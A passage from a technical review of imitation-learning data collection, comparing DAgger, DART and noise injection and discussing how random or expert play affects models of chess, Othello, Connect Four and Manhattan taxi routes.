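The two methods require different work from a human expert. In DAgger, the expert corrects a robot they are not controlling, which *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* describes as difficult and prone to mislabelling. *HG-DAgger* adds that experts may change their behaviour as they adapt to this arrangement, so the learner may copy actions quite different from their normal play. In DART, the expert performs the task and sees the effect of each correction, though heavy noise can still interfere.

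DART is also safer than DAgger during data collection. On Humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's reward by 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. *Navigation by Imitation in a Pedestrian-Rich Environment* (2018) considers DAgger acceptable for video games but not for a robot on a pavement, where a bad policy could hurt someone. As a compromise, its method trains on demonstrations first, then lets the robot drive until it is about to make a mistake, when the expert takes over. The method also records a fixed period before each takeover, so the data include the approach to the mistake.

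Standard DAgger needs more training rounds than DART. In the Humanoid experiment, DAgger retrained after each of 200 demonstrations. DART retrained once every 25 demonstrations after the first 50, and needed about a third of the computing time. Laskey and colleagues also tried retraining DAgger less often, which made it faster but much worse on Humanoid.

DAgger's main drawback for a board game with a solver is retraining, because labels are easy to get and a lost game harms nobody. Its data also suit only one learner, so a designer who plans to train several different models may prefer a dataset of random weak play that all of them can use.

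### A chess network without its search

The same mismatch between training and use appears in current chess networks. Leela's network was trained on games in which a tree search chose the moves, and it learned to predict how often the search examined each move. Some people now run the network without search and play its top move at once. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the search's preferences are an imperfect guide to the best move for a player that can't search, and that such a player reaches different positions from those in the training games.

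They addressed both by training the network further on 1,024 parallel games against itself, for 2,000 training steps. The training used reinforcement learning instead of expert labels, raising the probability of moves that improved the network's own estimate of the result and lowering the probability of moves that worsened it. The most successful version also penalized the network for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising.

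| Further training | Positions | Puzzles solved | Rating change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 93.85% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | Own games | 94.04% | −0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | Own games | 94.72% | +16.6 |
| Supervised learning on puzzle solutions | Lichess puzzles | 96.80% | −258.0 |

The original network's rating was 2374. A gain of 16.6 points is small, equal to an expected score of about 52%, and part of it may be luck because it is the best result among many settings. In the first two self-play rows, both networks trained on their own games, but only the one with the penalty gained rating points, so the positions alone can't explain the gain. A third version replaced the penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves. At its strongest setting, that bonus lowered the rating by 576 points when the network trained on its own games.

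The puzzle result is weaker evidence for training a network on positions it reaches itself than it appears. The network became much better at puzzles and much worse at chess, which Miłosz and colleagues attribute to training on positions from an outside source. But the puzzle training also changed the learning method and removed the penalty, and a puzzle always contains a winning idea to find, which most positions don't. A cleaner test would apply DAgger directly by letting the network play without search, having the full search label the positions it reaches, and comparing the result with training on the same number of search labels for the old positions.

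Such labels might also fix errors that reinforcement learning missed. In 390 of the puzzle positions that the original network got wrong, it gave the solution a probability below 5%. Two of the networks retrained with penalties for straying from the original solved none of these 390, but they solved about 41% of the positions where the original gave the solution a probability above 30%. Reinforcement learning can only reward moves that the network tries, while an expert can name a move that the network would never try.

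Self-play can also produce too narrow a range of positions. Without a penalty or bonus to keep its play varied, the network put 99.9% of its probability on a single sequence of four opening moves. A designer who collects positions from self-play therefore has to add variety, for example with random openings.

### Looking for positions where the analysis fails

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) use a model's errors to choose its training positions. Their model, QUEEN, combines a Leela network with a small language model. It produces a recommended move, a likely continuation and an explanation in words.

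Each round starts with about 400,000 positions from human games, puzzles and the model's own games against Stockfish. From its own games, the pipeline keeps every position where the player to move made a mistake and an eighth of the others. It then searches for a useful training position as follows:

1. The model suggests three moves in the starting position. If Stockfish finds that all three are mistakes, its best move replaces the worst of them.
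2. The model analyses the three positions that follow.
3. If any of these analyses recommends a mistake or badly misjudges the position, the search moves to that position and starts again from step 1, up to a limit of five attempts.
4. If all three analyses are sound, a second language model combines them into one explanation for the position before them.
5. The pipeline keeps the explanation only if its main line improves on the model's original one, according to Stockfish.

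The process aims to find positions that the model can't yet analyse correctly, but where it can correctly analyse the positions one move later. Looking one move ahead then gives the model a better answer to learn from. Unlike DAgger, this process creates training examples mostly from the model's own analysis, which Stockfish checks, sometimes supplying a move.

After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. It fell from 2539 to 2434 in one round, but each rating comes from just 32 games, so that drop may be chance. The overall rise is far too large to be chance. Bhaskar and colleagues did not train a version without the search for faulty analysis, so it is unclear how much that step contributed. They did test versions without the Leela network or the early lessons in reading the board, but they ran those tests before the seven rounds began.

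### Harder positions are not always better

Steering games towards the positions where a model errs most may seem a natural way to help it learn from its mistakes. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020) tried this in 14 board games in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*. In their basic method, a fast policy learns to copy the choices of a slower tree search and also guides that search. They added another policy, meant to steer play towards positions where the fast policy and the search disagreed, and gave it a 10% influence on every move.

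On average, this lowered the win rate, possibly because the added policy found positions that were hard to predict but rarely mattered in serious play. However, under a ranking method that gives less credit for beating weak opponents, one of the two versions came out slightly ahead of ordinary training. Training lasted only 200 games, and the policies were simple and linear. Replaying difficult positions more often during training, without changing the games, helped slightly at first.

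Rajamäe (2026), in *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, instead gave a self-taught chess program an expert's move whenever the results within its search varied unusually widely. The program made more mistakes in these uncertain positions, so it was sensible to use the expert there. The programs with expert help consistently beat the one without it, but the improvement was small for the number of expert moves used. In the uncertain positions, the program's estimate of who was winning largely determined its move, and the expert's moves had trained a different part of the network.

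### Does a bad early learner waste labels?

Another objection is that the first policies play so badly that the expert labels positions no competent player will ever see. Ross and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In early rounds of the Mario experiment, the learner stayed pressed against the same obstacle for long stretches and filled the dataset with near-copies of one state.

One remedy is to let the expert make some of the moves at first. When Mario gets stuck, the expert can free him, and the rest of the stage then produces more varied states. Halving the expert's share of the moves every round, starting from 100%, raised the average distance from 2,980 to 3,030, an improvement of less than 2%. Reducing the share by only a tenth each round made learning much slower. In this case, the waste from getting stuck therefore hurt learning only slightly, and too much help from the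 expert hurt it more.

Training on expert moves first also reduces the problem, since the learner is already competent when it starts generating positions. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly trained their model first on 8,602 explanations from a stronger language model. They also kept only a fifth of the lopsided positions from the model's own games. Miłosz and colleagues had their network play more decisively once a game was nearly settled, so that it trained less on positions where the result was no longer in doubt.

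In QUEEN's first round, the weak starting model yielded only 150,000 usable examples, compared with about 250,000 in a typical later round. Yet that round raised the model's rating by 242 points, more than any other. Weak models are easier to improve, so the larger gain doesn't prove that their mistakes make better data.

In a two-player game, the blunders from early training rounds may even be useful, because a model that will face beginners needs examples of how to exploit such mistakes. The designer can collect these examples by having the solver label both players' turns. Strange positions from the early rounds are a more serious problem for a small network, which may have to fit thousands of them and so play worse in the positions it will meet. Dropping the earliest rounds would help, although DAgger's guarantee assumes that the learner trains on data from every round.

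## How much randomness to add, and what to record

One dataset of random weak play can train several models, but its designer has to choose the amount of randomness in advance. Games with too little randomness contain few mistakes to learn from, while those with too much lack the late positions of well-played games, which the model will also encounter.

### Random moves per game

If a game lasts 30 moves, counting both players' turns, and each move is random with probability $p$, the chance that the game contains no random move is $(1-p)^{30}$. A rate of 5% leaves 21% of games with no random move, 10% leaves 4%, and 20% leaves about 0.1%. If only one player makes random moves, the exponent falls to 15 and the shares rise to 46%, 21% and 4%.

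These figures depend heavily on the length of the game. To leave half the games without a random move, the designer needs a rate of about 2.3% per move when games last 30 moves, but only 0.9% when they last 80. At a rate of 10%, 59% of games are still free of random moves after five moves, 21% after 15 and 4% after 30. A fixed rate therefore produces many games with sound openings, but very few that stay sound to the end.

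With a mixture of rates, the number of random moves varies more from game to game than with a fixed rate that has the same average. The table shows how many random moves a 30-move game contains under three fixed rates and two mixtures that each average 10%.

| Rate of random moves | None | 1 or 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every game | 21% | 60% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 10% in every game | 4% | 37% | 52% | 7% |
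| 20% in every game | 0.1% | 4% | 38% | 57% |
| Half the games at 0, half at 20% | 50% | 2% | 19% | 29% |
| A third each at 0, 5% and 25% | 40% | 20% | 13% | 27% |

The first mixture has plenty of perfect games and chaotic ones, but few with only one or two random moves. Games with one or two random moves are the most like a decent player's, so the second mixture, which also includes a low rate, is probably more useful. Razlighi and colleagues' six rates for Connect Four follow the same logic.

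The coverage coefficient from earlier gives a more exact reason to mix rates. If every game has 20% random moves, the position after 30 expert moves in a row can be about 800 times rarer in the data than in games between experts. If a third of the games have no random moves, it can be at most three times rarer. The same limit of three applies to positions from games at the other two rates. The drawback of mixing is that there are only a third as many games at each rate.

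### How small errors grow in continuous control

The best theory of how to add randomness comes from continuous control, where actions are numbers such as steering angles. Suppose a car's distance from the centre of its lane grows by 10% at every step unless the driver corrects it. If $x_t$ is the distance and $u_t$ the correction, then

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1\,x_t + u_t$$

An expert who always chooses $u_t = -0.6\,x_t$ halves the car's distance from the centre at every step. But if all the demonstrations start at the centre, the car never leaves it and every recorded correction is zero. A learner can fit this data perfectly by never steering. If its car starts one millimetre off centre, it will be almost 14 metres off after 100 steps.

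This car is unstable, since small disturbances grow without help from the driver. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can also grow exponentially in systems that are stable in a strong sense. Take two runs of such a system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The system is stable if

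$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert$$

for some $C \ge 1$ and some $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The effect of any one disturbance then fades exponentially, as long as later actions do not respond to it. A learner's actions do respond, because they depend on the state, and the wrong response can make the disturbance grow.

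The proof uses two possible systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations don't contain enough information to tell which system is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor copy of either expert. A learner that copies well on the recorded states must therefore risk destabilising one of the systems.

In the tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues construct, a learner's error on the expert's states can be as small as some $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. When the learner acts for itself, its error on at least one of the tasks is no smaller than a constant times

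$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\; c\}$$

where $c$ depends on how sharply the learned policy can change from state to state. Until it reaches that cap, the bound doubles with every 14 extra steps.

This result applies to smooth policies that look only at the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same everywhere. It need not hold for more complicated policies. If the system may be unstable, though, no method that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behavioural cloning works if the expert's data are spread out enough around its usual path.

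In their simulation of a stable system built to be hard to imitate, cloned policies accumulated error through feedback until they did worse than random actions or no action at all. Random actions and inaction started with larger errors, but these did not build up.

The exponential result doesn't apply to board games because a discrete move either matches the expert's or doesn't. A learner that predicts every steering angle to within a thousandth of a degree may never match one exactly. Its error rate $\varepsilon$ would then be 100%, and the quadratic bound would be uninformative.

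### Disturbing the expert's actions

If expert data are too narrow, a designer can widen them by disturbing the expert. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse a simple form of noise injection:

1. Choose a noise size $\sigma$ and a share $\alpha$ of runs to leave undisturbed.
2. In the undisturbed runs, record the expert's states and actions as usual.
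3. In the other runs, let the expert choose an action at each step, add a random disturbance of size up to $\sigma$, and execute the result.
4. Record the action the expert chose, without the disturbance.
5. Train one policy on all the runs by behavioural cloning.

In the car example, a disturbance might push the car 10 centimetres off centre. The expert corrects by −6 centimetres, and that one pair of position and correction rules out the policy of never steering.

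Unlike DAgger and DART, this method collects all its data before training and needs no input from the learner. It works because the injected noise and the learner's mistakes both enter the system through its actions, so they push it in the same directions. The noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where disturbances grow most, so the data contain the most corrections where the learner needs them most. The data contain few corrections in directions where disturbances die out quickly, but the learner needs few there.

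The main theorem assumes that half the runs are undisturbed. Let $J_{\text{data}}$ be the learner's squared error in copying actions on this mixed data, added up over a run. Let $J_{\text{run}}$ be the squared distance between the learner's run and the expert's, also added up over the steps, with each step counting for at most 1. Then, leaving out constants that depend on the system and the policies,

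$$J_{\text{run}} \lesssim \frac{T}{\sigma^2}\,J_{\text{data}}$$

Going from 150 steps to 300 doubles this bound, whereas an error growing as $1.05^T$ would increase by a factor of about 1,500. Doubling the noise level $\sigma$ divides the bound by four, but $\sigma$ must stay below a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are.

### Why some runs stay undisturbed

Disturbing every run creates a new gap in the data. To prove this, Zhang and colleagues use a system in which the next state is the current state plus the action. The expert's action is minus the current state, so without noise the state reaches zero in one step and stays there. With noise, each state after the first equals the latest disturbance. If the disturbances all have length $\sigma$, none of these states is close to zero.

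A learner can therefore copy the expert perfectly on every noisy run and still act wrongly at zero, where the undisturbed expert spends nearly all its time. Smoothness limits the error, because the policy has to be correct again about $\sigma$ away from zero, but the squared error can still be proportional to $\sigma^4$. More noisy runs of the same kind won't reduce this error, but a single undisturbed run would expose it.

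The undisturbed runs also change how much noise the designer can use. For data with noise in every run, Zhang and colleagues first derive a weaker bound, proportional to

$$\frac{J_{\text{data}}}{\sigma^2} + \sigma^2$$

if we again leave out constants and the factor of $T$. More noise reduces the first term but increases the second. If $J_{\text{data}}$ is 0.0001, the best choice is $\sigma = 0.1$, which gives 0.02. With half the runs undisturbed, the second term disappears. If the system tolerates $\sigma = 1$, the bound falls to 0.0001, which is 200 times smaller. The exact ratio means little, because the constants differ. But the calculation explains why designers who disturb every run may conclude that only tiny amounts of noise are safe.

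### HalfCheetah and Humanoid

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, and Humanoid has a human shape and can fall over. The experts were neural networks already trained by reinforcement learning. Each run lasted up to 300 steps. For every setting, they trained five learners and tested them on 100 new runs.

The HalfCheetah experiments used noise sizes of 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with half the runs undisturbed. Large enough noise improved performance substantially over plain cloning and brought it level with DAgger and DART. A size of 1.0 is a strong disturbance, changing each of the robot's six action values by about 0.4 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

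They also tested datasets with 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% undisturbed runs at a noise size of 0.5. Mixing noisy and undisturbed runs helped, but the exact share made little difference once there were enough noisy runs. A refined version of their theorem predicts this. The learner needs the noisy runs mainly to learn to stay near the expert's path. After that, further improvement depends mostly on its accuracy on that path.

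On Humanoid, too much noise makes the robot fall, which ends the run early, so Zhang and colleagues capped the noise at the level where the expert still completed about 80% of the possible steps. Simple noise gave reliable results here, while DAgger and DART sometimes did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the poor performance of DAgger's partly trained policies and to the aggressive way DART shapes its noise.

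The comparison may be unfair to DAgger, because the learner was retrained only five times, and Laskey and colleagues found that retraining DAgger less often made it much worse on Humanoid. They also found that equal noise in every direction worked poorly, which seems to contradict the newer result. The difference may come from the undisturbed runs or from the noise sizes each group tried, but neither group tested this. The newer experiments show that a well-chosen amount of simple noise can be enough, but Zhang and colleagues leave open whether feedback from the learner would add any benefit.

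### The intended action and the executed one

After a disturbance, the designer can record either the action the expert intended or the action the robot executed. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on HalfCheetah with noise in every run. Recording the intended action improved performance, while recording the executed action was catastrophic.

If the intended action is recorded, one visit to a state gives the learner exactly the right action. If the executed action is recorded instead, the learner could in principle average out the noise, since the disturbances have no preferred direction. At a noise size of 1.0, the average of $m$ labels from the same state is typically off by $0.41/\sqrt{m}$ in each action value, so getting the error down to 0.01 takes about 1,700 labels. A robot with continuous states almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so the learner has to average over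 neighbouring states, where the right action may be different.

Averaging can also work in Connect Four, as the half-random player described earlier shows, but it needs many examples there too. Using a solver's labels removes that need.

The intended action can still be a misleading label for a model that predicts several actions at once. Suppose the model predicts the next eight actions from the current state. In a noisy run, the expert chose the later actions in response to disturbances that had not yet happened, so from the current state those actions look like random variation. Zhang and colleagues warn about this for robots. A board-game model that predicts a whole line of play would have the same problem if its labels came from successive turns of a partly random game. A solver can avoid this by computing the entire line from the current position.

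### Moving the state without moving the label

It takes less work to widen a dataset by copying a recorded state, changing it slightly and keeping the old label. In *Accelerating Visual Policy Learning with Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) do this in the first stage of training walking robots, pairing several noisy copies of each state with the original action. They point out that the copies broaden the range of states the policy is trained on but do not teach it how to recover. Later stages of their method search for better actions from the states reached during training.

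In the car example, training on these copies would teach the model the wrong correction. The original pair is "at the centre, no correction". A copy with the car moved 10 centimetres to the side would keep the label "no correction", when the right answer is −6. In the counter game, changing a pile of 19 to 18 and keeping the label "take three" would add direct evidence for the false rule.

Keeping the original labels makes sense when the change doesn't affect the right action. If a sensor reading is slightly wrong but the robot hasn't moved, the robot should act as before, and training on the copies teaches it to ignore the sensor error. Keeping the labels is harmful when the robot really has moved and needs to correct its position.

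ALVINN, the early self-driving project, shows how to change the state and the label together. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the original network on 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, seen from many positions and angles, rather than on altered camera images. He labelled each picture with the turn that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. In the same paper, he warned that a network trained on a real person's driving would also need examples of recovering from mistakes.

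A later version met this need by altering real images. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes a person driving at about four miles per hour while the network learned from the camera and the steering wheel. For each image, the software made 14 more in which the vehicle appeared shifted by up to 1.25 metres to either side and turned by up to six degrees. It changed each new image's steering label so that the vehicle would return to the point the driver had been heading for.

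The network learned from a set of 200 examples, and each new image and its 14 altered versions replaced 15 old ones. The program chose which examples to drop by matching steering directions, so that a long straight road did not make the network forget how to handle curves. After about five minutes, the network could drive the road by itself, and it reached 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed. Pomerleau reports no test without the altered images, so we don't know how much they contributed.

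The nearest equivalent in Connect Four is a mirror image. Reflecting the board and the recorded column gives another correct pair without running the solver again. But the reflected position is no weaker than the original, so mirror images don't add examples of play after mistakes. Other changes, such as removing a disc or a chess piece, have no simple rule for correcting the label, so the designer has to get a new one from the expert. They may also create a position that is impossible to reach in a real game, which never happens with random legal moves.

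Another option is to add noise only to the label and leave the state unchanged. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tested one such method, meant to keep a robot's behaviour varied so that later training has more to work with. It made the robot more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. On some tasks, though, it made a single attempt less likely to succeed, probably because the altered actions did not suit the unaltered states. A second method, which generated new states and actions together, kept the variety without lowering the success rate of single attempts.

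### Experts with memory

Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes that the expert's action depends only on the current state, but people often act on something they remember. A person assembling furniture may pause, or decide that one step is finished and move on to the next, and a single camera image shows neither decision.

In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested noise injection with a demonstrator of this kind, a program that screws a leg into a table top and tracks which step it has reached. They tried five noise sizes and left between 60% and 90% of the runs undisturbed. Moderate settings raised the success rate for several versions of the policy. The success rate fell when there were too few undisturbed runs, or when there was too much or too little noise.

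The share of undisturbed runs therefore mattered more here than in the HalfCheetah experiment. One possible reason is that the demonstrator, a program, keeps track of which step it is on. Suppose a disturbance knocks the leg out of line just after the program has moved on from aligning it to inserting it. The program does not go back a step, so it responds to a misaligned leg by inserting it, while elsewhere in the data it responds to a similar view by aligning the leg. A policy that receives only the current image lacks the information to choose the right response. Zeng and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because their disturbances were small compared with the demonstrator's movements. They also caution that several biases make the experiment hard to interpret.

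Earlier images show the policy movement, which normally gives a clue to what the demonstrator intends, but in a noisy run that movement also includes the random disturbances. Zeng and colleagues therefore gave the policy a single image in this test.

Corrections collected from the learner's own mistakes can have the same weakness. In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues added three rounds of 40 corrections each to 200 demonstrations from a program with memory. The corrections fixed ordinary errors, such as missing the hole. But the robot kept lining up the leg without inserting it, because the demonstrator making the corrections still based its choices on things the policy couldn't see.

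Labels from an exact solver do not have this problem, but labels from a chess engine may have it to a small extent. Many engines keep results from earlier searches, so the move they choose in a position may depend on what they analysed before it. Clearing the stored results before labelling each position prevents this.

### What carries over to board games

The proof that noise injection works relies on smoothness. It treats the system as linear near the expert's path, so a few nearby examples can show how the right action changes as the state moves away from that path. The noise must be small enough for this approximation to hold. In a board game, the right move doesn't change smoothly with the position, as the piles of 18 and 19 showed. The designer also can't make a random legal move smaller, but can make such moves rarer or use an engine to exclude the worst blunders.

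The proof also assumes a version of the quick recovery described earlier, in which the effects of a disturbance fade under the expert's control. But a chess player who loses a queen may play perfectly from then on and never get back to the kind of position they had before.

Without smoothness, covering mistakes depends more on the random moves, which rarely produce any particular combination of mistakes. At a rate of 10% in Connect Four, with all seven columns open, the chance of playing a particular wrong column on a given turn is 1 in 70. The chance of two particular mistakes on two given turns is 1 in 4,900, and for three it is 1 in 343,000. Even a dataset of 200,000 games would probably miss most such triples. The model must learn patterns that apply across positions, and the control theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

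The advice to record the expert's choice carries over to board games because it doesn't depend on smoothness. The reason for keeping some games free of random moves also carries over, and may be stronger there. In Zhang and colleagues' example, smoothness limits how badly the learner can act in states missing from the noisy data, but nothing similar limits how bad a model's move can be in a missing board position.

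If the expert is deterministic, though, the undisturbed half of the games will all be identical, and removing duplicates will reduce 100,000 of them to one. The designer can vary these games by having the expert choose at random among equally good moves, or by starting the games from different sound openings.

The board-game experiments described so far do not show which rate of random moves is best, because none of them changes only the rate. A direct test in Connect Four would take little compute. The same network would be trained on datasets with rates of 0, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and on a mixture of them. Every dataset would use the same solver and contain the same number of distinct positions. The models would then play full games against opponents ranging from perfect to random. The best rate may well depend on the opponent, and a single average score could hide this.

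## What models trained on random games do off the usual path

Some researchers train one model on expert play and another on play that is random from start to finish, then test how well each performs when a game or a journey takes an unusual course. This is a cruder comparison than one between different rates of random moves. It also differs from the remedy because the random moves are used as labels. The second model never trains on a move chosen because it was good, so it can learn mainly the rules.

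### Championship games and random games in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. To tell whether a move is legal, a model that reads only the list of moves has to work out the current colours of discs that may have flipped several times.

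Li and colleagues trained one model on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On held-out games, the first model's most likely next move was illegal 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the second model and 93.29% for an untrained network. They also trained small networks, called probes, to read the board from each model's internal activity. The best probe got 9.4% of squares wrong for the championship model and 1.7% for the model trained on random games.

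Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, put the same two models through a *detour test*. On each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's move with another legal one, either chosen at random or the one the model gave the lowest probability. A game counted as valid only if every move the model chose was legal.

| Moves replaced | Championship model, random replacements | Championship model, least likely replacements | Random-game model, random replacements | Random-game model, least likely replacements |
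|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 66% | 70% | 99% | 98% |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 97% | 99% |
| 25% | 1% | 1% | 97% | 96% |
| 50% | 1% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

An Othello game lasts about 60 moves, so at a rate of 1%, around 55% of games contain no replacement. Since 66% of the championship model's games were valid, only about a quarter of the games with a replacement can have stayed valid. This estimate is rough because the 66% has a standard error of five points, but it suggests that one odd move usually caused an illegal one later.

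The championship model's perfect score without detours probably reflects a single repeated game, since a model that always plays its most likely move produces the same game every time. Its 5.17% error rate, by contrast, comes from thousands of different championship games.

The model trained on random games also did better than the one trained on championship games in two further tests. In the first, two openings lead to the same board, and the model should accept the same continuations after both. The random-game model passed 98% of the time and the championship model almost never. In the second, two openings lead to different boards, and the model should detect continuations that are legal on only one of them. The random-game model detected all of them, and the championship model detected 27%.

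The second test is partly biased against a model of good play. Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted only if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%, and a model of championship play should give a legal but terrible move less than that. Both tests also take their boards from random games, which resemble the training data of only one of the models. The detour test avoids the first problem because it uses only the model's top choice. It still has the second, since random detours produce games much like those the random-game model was trained on.

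### Three ways of crossing Manhattan

The main experiment in the same study used taxi routes. The researchers turned the streets of Manhattan into a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gives a starting point, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southeast", and a marker for the end of the ride. They built three datasets:

- *Shortest paths* has 2.9 million rides, each following the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride.
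- *Noisy shortest paths* has 31 million. The researchers added a random amount to the length of every street, as traffic might, and found the shortest routes again. They did this 50 times.
- *Random walks* has 91 million. Each starts at a random intersection and takes random legal turns, and the place where it happens to stop becomes the destination.

The table shows the share of valid rides when random legal turns replaced some of the model's own.

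| Turns replaced | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

A ride in the shortest-path data has about 38 turns on average. If the test rides were similar, about 68% of them had no detour at the 1% rate, which is almost exactly the share that stayed valid. Nearly every ride with at least one detour must therefore have failed, even though this model found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

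The noisy dataset shows that variety alone does not help. Changing the street lengths produces different routes, but each is still efficient under some pattern of traffic, and none includes a wrong turn followed by a recovery. At 1%, the noisy model scored even lower than the shortest-path model, probably because its rides were longer, at about 52 turns, so more of them contained a detour.

### How much is due to the amount of data?

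The random Othello dataset was almost 180 times as large as the championship one, so its size could explain the difference in error rates. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on different amounts of the same two datasets. These are the shares of illegal moves for GPT-2, a small model of the same general type as the original:

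| Training games | Championship | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| 200,000 | | 13.6% |
| 2 million | | 10.4% |
| Full dataset | 5.6% | under 0.1% |

When trained on 20,000 games, all seven models made fewer illegal moves if the games came from championships than if they were random. Training on 2 million random games still left more errors than training on the full championship set of just over 100,000. The well-known gap in error rates, 5.17% for championship training and 0.01% for random training, therefore comes from the number of random games used.

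This does not settle what happens off the usual path, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on held-out games of the kind it had trained on. Championship games are more alike than random ones, so a model should need fewer of them to learn what usually comes next. Neither study ran the detour test on Othello models trained on equal numbers of games. Doing so would take little work and would show how much of the championship model's collapse is due to narrow data and how much to scarce data.

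The error rate also grew when the models had to produce two moves at a time. It rose from under 0.1% to 5.2% for GPT-2 trained on the full random set, and from 5.6% to 28.1% for the championship version. The error rate for single moves in recorded games is evidently a poor guide to how a model does when it has to continue on its own.

The Manhattan study offers a better-controlled comparison between its noisy and random-walk models, which had the same design and 1.5 billion parameters each. The shortest-path model had only 89 million. The noisy model went through its data five times and the random-walk model only once, so the noisy model processed more text in total, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion. The random-walk data had three times as many different rides, but that advantage seems much too small to explain why 100% of the random-walk model's rides survived detours at a rate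 of 10%, compared with 3% of the noisy model's.

Changing the training objective has had much less effect than changing the routes. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) retrained models of the smaller size on the shortest-path data. They trained some to predict the next eight turns instead of one, and the most elaborate version also had to predict its own internal state after those turns. With detours at a rate of 1%, the share of valid rides rose from 69% to 73%. The random-walk model reached 99%, but it was also larger.

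### Random walks have a usual path too

Training on random walks did not prepare the model for every detour. It failed about a quarter of its rides when random turns replaced 75% of its own, and about half when the replacements were the turns to which it assigned the lowest probability. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the model's routes and found streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

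Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. They found a separate pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. They also edited the activity during rides so that it encoded an intersection next to the destination instead of the current one. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the edit worked in at least one ride, meaning that the model's next move was the one that would finish the ride from the encoded intersection. So the model had a good map and used it, but its errors came from losing track of where it was.

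The model packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal activity, so their patterns overlap. If the pattern for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the current one. Many of these mix-ups do no harm, since intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern or removed the interference, the model made far fewer illegal turns.

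The signal is especially weak when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. A typical random walk ends only about nine moves from where it began, and only 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides are both that late and that far from the destination. A forced turn was no more disruptive than any other turn. But the least likely legal turn almost always leads away from the destination, and enough of these turns in a row lead to states that the random walks hardly cover.

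Random games leave the same kind of coverage gap as expert data, but different states are missing. For a board-game model trained only on random games, the missing states would be the late positions of well-played games.

The short distances also affect the comparison between the three models. Vafa and colleagues tested each model on destinations from its own kind of data, so the random-walk model's destinations were nearer. When they drew starting points and destinations at random for all three models and added no detours, about 75% of the shortest-path model's rides were valid, compared with 65% for the noisy model and 80% for the random-walk model. Training on random walks therefore had only a small advantage over training on shortest paths for long trips without detours.

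Better training objectives may still help models learn more from the same random data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) retrained models on the 91 million random walks and had one of them predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. Every model scored 100% on predicting a legal next turn, but the one with the extra task planned better and had a more compact internal representation of the city.

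### Chess seems to reverse the result

Balogh and Jelasity made a similar comparison in chess, and the models trained on human games failed less often. Against an opponent that played random legal moves, their model trained on 10 million random games failed in 67% of games, while the model trained on 16 million human games failed in 11%. With 500,000 training games of each kind, the failure rates were 95% for random games and 82% for human games. The models were all the same size, and a second set with a different network design ranked in the same order.

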